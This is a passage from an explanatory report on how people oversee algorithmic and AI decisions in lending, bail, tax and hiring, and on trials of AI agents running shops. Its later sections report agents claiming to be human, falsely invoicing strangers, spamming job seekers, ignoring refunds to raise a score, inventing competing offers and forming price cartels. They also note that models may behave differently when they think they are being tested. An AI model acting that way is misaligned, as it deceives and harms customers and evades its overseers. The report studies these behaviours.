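Explanations are the most popular remedy, but the evidence on them is mixed. In the October 2026 review, people gained more from AI that gave an explanation. In the pension experiment, a short rationale had no detectable effect on how closely savers followed the advice. Researchers wrote in The Parliament Magazine that their participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

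*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested how wrong AI suggestions affect decisions about tutoring. People who saw them made more mistakes than people without AI, whether the suggestion came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. These results may be compatible. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive raises average performance if the advice is usually right, but an overseer needs an explanation that helps them recognize wrong advice. Expertise helped somewhat, as professional tutors were wrong 66% of the time and crowdworkers 75.5% when the AI gave only a wrong label.

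Making corrections easier is a more promising approach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. A bank that requires a memo for every override is therefore likely to get fewer overrides, including fewer justified ones.

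Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that even a perfectly rational person can rely on AI too much. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer if:

AI's accuracy ≥ person's accuracy − (cost of effort ÷ value of being right instead of wrong)

Suppose a loan officer working alone would be right 90% of the time and the AI 85%. Reading the file takes effort that the officer values at €6, and a correct decision is worth €100 more to the officer than a wrong one. The effort therefore offsets 6 percentage points of accuracy, and the officer will accept the AI's answer whenever the AI is right more than 84% of the time. Here the officer accepts it despite being the better judge. A bonus of about €6.67 for each correct independent decision would offset the effort, so the officer would accept the AI's answer only when the AI was more accurate.

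The researchers tried such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images with an AI system's help. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus 3 more for each image they solved correctly without accepting the AI's answer. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus for independent work only on images where the AI had low confidence. All three groups could earn at most £1.80.

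The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the joint results of people and AI. The flat bonus encouraged people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. A bank could similarly reward independent work on files its system marks as uncertain. This would work only if the system's confidence scores were reliable, and it would give officers no extra reason to look for errors the system makes with high confidence.

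Asking people to decide before they see the advice should stop it from shaping their first impression. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this, and also recommends requiring people to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the advice. Holstein and colleagues say earlier work on prompts that force people to think is promising, though over-reliance remains a problem. The savers in the pension experiment all chose first and still moved about halfway towards the AI's advice. Since none of them saw the advice first, the experiment cannot show whether they would have moved further if they had.

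A bank could also use a formula to combine the officer's judgement with the AI's. In the fact-checking data, a formula that combined people's answers with the AI's estimates was right 75.3% of the time. The people themselves, who had already seen the AI's estimates when they answered, were right 73.3% of the time. The formula was barely better than the simpler method of dividing the cases.

There is less evidence that planting errors helps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training people on cases where the system is known to be wrong, but few studies seem to have tested this directly in economic decisions. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment had eight practice rounds in which they could see when the AI was right, and still rejected good advice later. Every recruiter with AI had this practice, so its effect is unknown.

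### What an hour in the laboratory leaves out

The AI systems in these experiments made frequent errors. The recruiters' two imperfect systems were wrong about 15% and 25% of the time, and the fact-checkers' AI was wrong on 27% of statements. If a lending system were wrong once in a thousand decisions, a person working at the fact-checkers' pace of 47 seconds a case would need about 13 hours, on average, to see one error. Few experiments could pay enough people to work that long, but the rarest errors may be the most expensive.

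The tasks were also short. The recruiters worked for an hour, and the typical fact-checker in the first stage finished in 44 minutes, including training. Someone who reviews insurance claims every day for five years might learn where the system goes wrong, or might stop checking for errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their averages do not establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

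The experiments had little bearing on participants' careers. A recruiter who wrongly ignored the AI risked only part of a $20 bonus. The pressures of a real job could make reviewers more careful than these volunteers, or more willing to agree with the AI.

Average accuracy also doesn't measure whether reviewers stop rare but serious misuse, which is part of the purpose of oversight. A bank's reviewers might overturn enough good loan decisions to cost it €50,000 a year, but once in ten years stop a €2 million fraud by noticing that a branch manager has been feeding false accounts into the system. Preventing the fraud is worth an average of €200,000 a year, four times the cost of the mistakes, yet an experiment with 30 honest files would record only the mistakes. An official might likewise refuse to use a tax authority's system to pick out the government's critics for audits. The experiments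 on recruiters, lenders and fact-checkers put nobody in that position, so they don't show how many people would notice such misuse, or how many of those would refuse to go along with it.

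## Field studies of officials and lenders who can override an algorithm

A bank that wants to know whether its loan officers improve on its AI system cannot tell whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. Studies of judges, tax inspectors and hiring managers who override an algorithm in their daily work have the same gap. Laboratory studies avoid it because the researchers know the right answer to every case they set.

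### The missing outcomes

Suppose a loan officer approves 80 of 100 applications and refuses 20. Four of the 80 borrowers default. If 16 of the refused applicants would also have defaulted, the officer saved the bank a lot of money. If only one would have, the officer did no better than someone refusing applicants at random. The bank's records look the same in both cases. Economists call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes (labels) exist only for the cases that someone selected.

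Random assignment can help estimate how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. Suppose the bank distributes applications at random, and a more lenient colleague approves all 100 in a similar batch, of which 10 default. The first officer's batch probably also contained about 10 bad loans. Four were among the 80 approvals, so about six were among the 20 refusals. Refusing 20 applicants at random would have avoided only about two, so the officer did better than chance. The colleague's results also show how the system would have performed. If only three of the 80 borrowers that the system rated safest defaulted, the system would have done better than the officer, whose approvals led to four defaults.

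The comparison has to hold the number of refusals fixed. An officer who refuses half of all applicants will usually have fewer defaults than a system that refuses a fifth, but that may only mean the officer is stricter.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed this approach to study judges who decide which defendants go free before trial. Few judges release everyone, so the economists estimated how outcomes change as release rates rise and extrapolated to a release rate of 100%. Without random assignment, their data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

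Researchers can also avoid this problem by randomly giving some people more freedom to override, or by paying independent experts to supply the right answers. Pakistan chose its income tax audits completely at random in some years, which let *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2025) estimate the revenue from an audit without relying on officials' choices.

### Hiring managers and bail judges

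An early field study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers learned whether each applicant had scored in the top, middle or bottom group, but could still hire whomever they liked. Using the test increased the average time that new employees stayed by about 15%, according to *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

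Managers who made many exceptions, for example by hiring from the middle group when they could have hired from the top one, ended up with worse employees than managers who stuck to the test and had similar applicants to choose from. If the exceptions had been made for good reasons, such as an impressive interview, those managers should have ended up with better employees. Comparing managers in this way does not require knowing how the rejected applicants would have done. However, the comparison judges hires mainly by how long they stayed, and a manager might reasonably prefer an excellent employee who leaves after a year.

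The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from the bail judges. Angelova and colleagues studied a large American city where judges receive a report on each defendant, with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason, and they generally decide from the report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes. By law, they should release most defendants while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. Judges work in rotating shifts, so defendants are assigned to them almost at random.

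In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than releasing people at random, though the 69% estimate has a wide margin of error. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

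The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Differences between judges were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in earlier and later cases after allowing for noise. But a court could not easily pick out the good judges. The estimates for individuals are imprecise, and neither years of experience nor the rate of overriding predicted who was good. The only clear predictor was a career in law enforcement, with former police officers less likely to be in the better group. A bank that wanted to let only its best loan officers override its system would face the same difficulty, and would have to wait years for some of the bad loans to default.

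### Knowing something the system does not

The more and less accurate judges treated the facts the algorithm uses, such as earlier arrests, in almost the same way. They differed in how they used private information, meaning anything the judge knows that the algorithm leaves out. The less accurate judges were harsher on defendants with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more lenient towards defendants whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

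In lending, extra information is most useful where the system has little data. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 companies that sell goods on credit, so each customer is in effect a borrower. The companies had nearly 500,000 customers in total and used credit scores and recommended credit limits from a platform called Credit2B. The researchers randomly gave half of the companies a slider to adjust the platform's recommendations and invited them to use their "expertise and private information".

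Companies that had the slider departed further from the recommendations and ended up with customers who paid better and had better credit scores. But all the improvement in credit risk came from private firms with neither public accounts nor social media. For other customers, the two groups of companies did equally well. The model might already have enough information about a bakery with a busy social media page, for example. The other companies could also depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. It was also short, and one of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board.

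Lending models have improved since then, but conversations with borrowers can still add useful information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a lender to small businesses in China that let AI make every decision from 2021 to mid-2023. Regulators then capped interest rates. The system could no longer charge risky borrowers enough, and it refused too many applicants for the company to grow. The lender hired new loan officers and gave them the final say. Its AI system uses more than 20,000 variables, and the officer also holds an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

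The table compares the system's recommendations with what the officers decided for loans they approved in 2024.

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length in months | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Estimated profit (yuan) | 13,377 | 13,153 |

The officers lent more, for longer and at lower rates, and their loans earned about 1.7% less. They did better than the AI on 52% of loans, but their worst decisions lost much more than their best ones gained. They added more value when their notes contained soft information, facts that are hard to put into a database. One officer wrote that the borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another that a builder had stable clients who paid on time. Such information was associated with extra profit of 0.2% to 0.9% of the amount lent, depending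 on the measure.

Selective labels limit what these figures can show, because Chen and colleagues have no results for applicants the officers turned away. The system had recommended refusing 61% of the loans in the sample, but it suggests an amount, rate and length even for applicants it would refuse. Chen and colleagues estimate the AI's profit from those terms, as if it had made the loan. They can therefore tell whether an officer improved on the suggested terms, but not whether the bank should have lent at all. They also assume that each borrower would have repaid a smaller and more expensive loan in the same way.

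Two other studies of lending found that people helped. *Second Opinions*, a 2026 conference paper, examines the American lender LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human checks. It finds that among borrowers with identical credit profiles, those who were checked paid higher interest. The increases predicted defaults better than the AI's prediction alone, so the reviewers had noticed real risks, apparently by reading the same information differently. But the reviewers may have raised some rates simply out of caution, in which case borrowers paid more because the reviewers were uncertain.

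In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Wang, Zhang and Lu had evaluators and algorithms assess loan applications together, varying the amount of information available and whether the algorithm's reasons were shown. Their joint decisions were better than those of either alone. Differences in how the evaluators and the algorithm judged applications affected how often they disagreed, but not how much the joint decisions improved. Evaluators were better at choosing when to disagree if the algorithm contradicted itself. In an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu recommends encouraging loan officers to question the AI's advice. The bail study suggests that this could lead to worse decisions by officers who are bad at choosing what to question.

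### Two tax offices in Senegal

Two experiments with Senegal's tax administration gave opposite results. In Dakar, officials used to estimate each property's value by looking at it and talking to the occupants. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods, with over 41,600 properties, to either this method or an algorithm. They avoided selective labels by having certified assessors independently value 2,289 of the properties.

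An algorithm that combined satellite images with details the officials had recorded reduced the average error by 45%. One that used no information from officials reduced it by 56%. It did better because officials had entered some of the details wrongly. The officials had undervalued expensive homes the most. Under their valuations, the most expensive fifth of properties faced an effective tax rate of 1.7%, against 3.8% for the cheapest fifth. The second algorithm raised the rate for the most expensive fifth to 6.6%, closer to the 8.6% that the tax code implies.

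The officials made this mistake mostly because they did not know what expensive homes were worth. They also made it when they valued properties from photographs and had nothing to gain, which suggests that corruption was not the cause. They were more useful for the cheapest fifth of properties, where they were less likely than the algorithm to set the value too high and made better use of local information. Knebelmann and colleagues recommend leaving those properties to officials and the rest to the algorithm.

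In the other experiment, inspectors chose half of Senegal's annual tax audit programme and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, found that the algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to be carried out than the inspectors' own, and detected 47% less evasion. Another version of the study puts the shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, so its size is uncertain, but the algorithm did clearly worse in both versions.

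Knebelmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the officials' skills and the algorithms' data. The audit inspectors were highly skilled, and their algorithm was closer to a checklist of good practice than a model calibrated on known cases of evasion. The property algorithm was trained on 4,916 professional valuations and compared with officials who had no training in valuation. Better data might change the result for audits too. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues use Italian tax records to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an algorithm's choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. Their method accounts for the fact that officials chose which taxpayers were audited in the past.

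Managers' knowledge of their staff can also be hard to replace. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that compared managers with an algorithm at assigning cases to analysts. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. Suggesting a completion date raised that share by about 4 points.

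Access to a good algorithm can improve officials' decisions while leaving them in charge. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial with 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided which reports to investigate. Giving workers an algorithm's assessment reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. *Better Together?* also estimates that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones.

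### Workload and feedback

People override algorithms less well when they are tired or overstretched. At the Chinese lender, officers added less value at the busiest times of day and in the half hour before dinner, though the effect was only about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the amount lent. Their contribution fell more, by about 0.7 to 1.4 points, on complicated applications, where the borrower had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officer did not know. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the differences between loans than soft information did.

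A randomised experiment in car lending suggests that the common plan of automating easy cases and giving people the difficult ones can go wrong. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. People matched the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but did worse on risky and complex ones. This seems to conflict with the slider experiment, where people helped with the most opaque customers. A case can be difficult because there is too much information to combine or too little, and people seem to have an advantage only when there is too little and they can find out more. A bank should therefore send its officers applicants like a bakery with no credit history, and be more careful about sending them applicants like a company with nine existing loans.

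Selective labels also make it hard for officials to learn from their decisions. A judge may hear about a released defendant who commits a crime, but can never find out that a detained one would have behaved well, so vivid failures can have too much influence on later decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Over the next four shifts, the less accurate judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer defendants in unrelated cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. Release rates hardly changed among the more accurate judges.

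Regular figures on results may be more useful. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting the default rate on an officer's loans from the previous 12 months in performance reviews. After that, soft information added more value and personal connections did less damage, but fatigue and complexity did more harm, perhaps because officers were trying to weigh more things at once. The whole company changed its policy on the same day, so other changes that summer could explain part of the difference.

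Public pressure can change how officials use an algorithm without much changing the results. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges who were about to face re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon after the election, and misconduct rates changed little.

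### Pursuing a different aim

Most of these studies judge people by the outcome the algorithm was built to predict, so someone who ignores the algorithm to pursue a different goal will look incompetent. In the slider experiment, companies took worse credit risks on customers that their competitors also wanted, which would be a mistake if credit risk were all that mattered. But they gained more future sales from doing so, and the trade-off may have been sensible.

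Overseers can also have aims that conflict with the institution's. At the Chinese lender, officers added less value when they had personal connections with the borrower or with the colleague who brought in the application. They also did worse late on Fridays, when some may have needed a few more approvals to meet their weekly targets. In car lending, the algorithm's advantage over underwriters was largest around thresholds where their interests were likely to conflict with the lender's. Both patterns fit the economic theory that a bank loses more by leaving a decision to an officer when the officer's interests differ from its own.

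Criminal sentencing is a better setting than bail for studying mercy, because a sentencing judge may legitimately consider more than risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines judges who received a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending. The judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest other objectives. The scores brought no detectable improvement in public safety and did not reduce imprisonment. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a defendant's risk score, but many judges treat it as a reason for leniency, which would look like an error in a study that measured only reoffending.

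Angelova and colleagues tested this objection by counting missed court dates, new arrests or violent crimes alone, and then by weighting each offence by its cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The researchers also tested whether judges were trading accuracy for racial fairness. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges, so fairness does not explain the others' poor results. When the researchers divided defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group. These tests cannot detect mercy that depends on a defendant's particular circumstances, such as a sick parent at home. Bail law in that city does not allow judges to act on such circumstances, but some may do so anyway.

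Sweden's public employment service offers a more direct test because it has two official aims. One is to give its job-search programmes to the people most likely to stay unemployed. The other is to raise overall employment, which means choosing the people the programmes help most. The service's algorithm predicts only who is likely to stay unemployed. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examined 130,705 decisions from 2022 by 892 caseworkers, whom the booking system assigned to jobseekers roughly at random.

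Caseworkers were worse than the algorithm at identifying people who could find work alone. Among those they left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only about 20% of caseworkers did better. The algorithm was not especially accurate (68% according to the agency, compared with 57% for random classification), and the agency replaced it the following year.

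Caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from one type of recommendation. When they wrote that someone had a high chance of finding work, they did better than random selection. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction cannot explain the whole shortfall and that caseworkers were probably also pursuing other aims. Whatever those aims were, overriding the algorithm reduced employment overall.

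Fairness may have been one of the caseworkers' aims. The algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified, and caseworkers moved some places to jobseekers born in Sweden. Employment then fell among the Swedish-born jobseekers and did not change among the immigrants. In another experiment at employment agencies, Arni and Körtner (2026) found that caseworkers who received predictions put more effort into people who were likely to find work quickly, although the agencies had introduced the predictions to shift effort towards people at risk of long unemployment.

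Apparent differences in judgement can also come from fear of blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations for some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. One explanation is that judges already wanted to release these people and felt safer doing so when they could point to the algorithm if something went wrong. Officials may therefore follow a recommendation because it gives them cover for a decision they already favoured.

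Even well-meant leniency can be arbitrary. When officials in Dakar valued properties from photographs, they valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired. People there see retirement as a sign of vulnerability, but retired owners did not have cheaper properties or lower incomes than other owners. A government that wants to protect pensioners could write a discount into the tax code, which would apply to every pensioner regardless of which official handled the case.

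## Trials of AI agents that run businesses, trade or set policy

Since 2025, several companies have run trials in which an AI agent controls the budget, while people carry out its orders and step in when something goes wrong. In contrast, judges, loan officers and caseworkers who use AI systems receive a recommendation that they can ignore.

### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge and when to reorder, and it answered customers on the office chat system. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling the agent, acted as its wholesaler.

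The two companies also chose the agent's objective. In instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, they told the agent that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced the end of discount codes, then brought them back within days. One morning it also claimed to be a person and said it would deliver goods in a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered this.

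Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent, Claudius, could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure that made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before quoting for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery dates got later, but both became more realistic.

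Adding a second AI agent as chief executive helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the full price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared many of the same blind spots.

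Requiring a human to approve purchases also left gaps. An employee asked the shop to fix a price in advance for onions in January, and the agents proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The shop would pay the difference if the market price turned out higher, and the employee would pay it if the price was lower. At a market price of $0.80 a pound, the shop would have lost only $60, but a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another employee happened to know this and stopped the deal. The contract involved no purchase until January, so a person who checked only purchases might never have seen it.

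Many of the remaining failures came from customers who were trying to trick the agent. Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system, and they talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them behave more like a friend than a shopkeeper. The losses exaggerate what an ordinary shop would suffer, because most office customers would not spend months haggling for fun. But people applying for loans have much more to gain from finding wording that persuades an AI system.

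### Larger budgets

By August 2025, seven of these vending machines had made more than $14,000 in total sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The company then signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna a credit card, $100,000 and the task of opening a store there. Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Five months after the store opened, $60,000 was left, and the store's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model.

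Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The agent tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the staff do the physical work. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna has the title of manager, but some of the real authority rests with the clerk, who can see the shop. For example, he sometimes ignores Luna's instructions to check something in the back because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended.

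In August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that someone had to remind Luna of the policy it had written. According to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), the agent running a café in Stockholm ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas noticed these mistakes at once, but a wrong assumption in a thousand-page budget would be much harder to notice.

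Two trials in late 2026 tested the newest models with fewer people involved. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a research group gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. After email providers blocked its messages, one model billed strangers over $12,000 for work it had not done. The group immediately voided all the invoices. Another model collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam.

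The other trial used the strongest public models of November 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses, with $1,000 per business. Andon Labs told them to make a profit, but banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. All fifteen businesses lost money over 77 hours. The sales figures in the table come from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

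| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $697.91 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it did the least, spending only $65 per business on advertising and applying the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An owner who wanted a business that would last might well prefer Claude Fable 5.2, which attracted customers but spent too much to get them. Its service for printing funeral programmes brought in $338 but lost $503, so it must have cost about $840 to run.

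Three days is a short time in which to make a profit, and Andon Labs had no human entrepreneurs start businesses under the same conditions. The losses exclude the cost of running the models. In the best available comparison with people, Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into purchases, while businesses run by people typically convert about 4%. The newest models also fall short on ordinary office work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee.

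### A simulated year

Simulations cost less than real shops, and they let researchers repeat the same year with different models. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the first version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business, in which every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered.

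The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine business for a simulated year. The agent pays $2 a day for its machine, finds suppliers online and negotiates with them by email. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, and customers ask for refunds. According to the agent's instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year will count.

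In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Vending-Bench 2 ranking with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The ranking did not yet include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's guide to the test, *Vending-Bench 2*, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's average. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000, although GPT-6 Astra alone raised the record by more than $4,300. Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 figure, and nobody has shown that a person could earn that much under the same conditions.

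Agents that forget orders or sell below cost lack the ability to do the job well, and newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Other behaviour results from the objective the agents are given. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents compete by running vending machines at the same location, and they can trade and make agreements with one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. It also invented competing offers when negotiating with suppliers.

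Andon Labs had chosen an objective that counted money but not whether customers received the refunds they were owed, so ignoring those customers raised the score. A more capable agent will usually find more savings of this kind. GPT-5.6 Sol still won after paying $655 in refunds, though, so the objective did not make such behaviour necessary. *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company's tests, describes an earlier set of Arena instructions that also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Businesses seldom give human managers such a narrow goal, since managers already know about the law and the firm's reputation.

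Price-fixing has not declined steadily from one Claude model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also earned much less. A month later, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 5, released in July, recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices and dividing products among competitors. It also broke 11 price truces, and in one case a competitor did not know for a week.

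Developers can apparently reduce this behaviour through training, but a company may not want the better-behaved model if it loses sales by using it. The results also may not carry over to real businesses. Five days before Andon Labs published its findings on Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Models might behave worse when they think they are in a game, although Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson argues that nobody has shown they can reliably tell a simulation from real operations. The fifteen real businesses from November offer little evidence on price-fixing by the newest models, because the businesses mostly sold different things.

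### High prices without an agreement

The agents in the Arena made their deals in messages, which a supervisor could read. Pricing algorithms can also reach high prices without communicating. Suppose two online shops sell the same mixer, which costs each of them €60. If both charge €100, each sells 10 a day. If both charge €80, each sells 12, but if only one does, it sells 24 and the other sells none.

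| Prices | First shop's daily profit | Second shop's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge €100 | €400 | €400 |
| First charges €80, second €100 | €480 | €0 |
| Both charge €80 | €240 | €240 |

If the shops competed for only one day, each would earn more by charging €80, whatever the other charged. But they compete every day. A shop that cuts its price gains €80 on the first day. If its rival matches the cut on the second day, each earns €240, €160 less than before, and the first shop has lost more than it gained.

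An algorithm can learn this through trial and error. Q-learning, a common method, keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible price, given what both shops charged last time. The algorithm usually picks the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and updates the estimate for the price it chose based on the resulting profit.

Emilio Calvano and three co-authors (2020) let pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market. They programmed each one only to maximise its own profit and gave it no way to communicate. The algorithms typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have earned. They also learned to punish price cuts, although nobody had programmed them to. When the economists forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

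That learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be impractical for a shop that changes its prices once a day. Language models need far less practice because their training text already includes a great deal about business. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024) asked agents based on GPT-4 to set prices for competing firms and maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than competitive firms would. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, and the agents' written plans mentioned avoiding price wars. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the cartels that Fable 5 formed don't suggest that newer models compete harder.

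Algorithms can also reach a similar result by learning badly. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied simulated traders who have private information about an asset. Their work, as Hadfield and Koh describe it, shows that an algorithm can learn from random price movements not to trade aggressively. Suppose an aggressive trade earns €12 on average and a cautious one earns €8. If the first few aggressive trades lose money, the algorithm's estimate of what they earn drops below €8 and it stops making them, so the estimate is never corrected. An algorithm that is lucky at first keeps trading aggressively, and its estimate moves toward the true average. More and more algorithms therefore become cautious, and when all of them are, they share higher profits at other investors' expense.

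Better models may affect these two mechanisms in opposite ways. An algorithm that explored more would discover that aggressive trades are profitable, and Hadfield and Koh cite work in which forced exploration pushed prices back towards the competitive level. But an algorithm that was better at predicting its rival's reaction would learn sooner that price cuts lead to retaliation. Hadfield and Koh also cite evidence of uncompetitive pricing outside simulations, at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017.

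### What a reviewer at one shop would see

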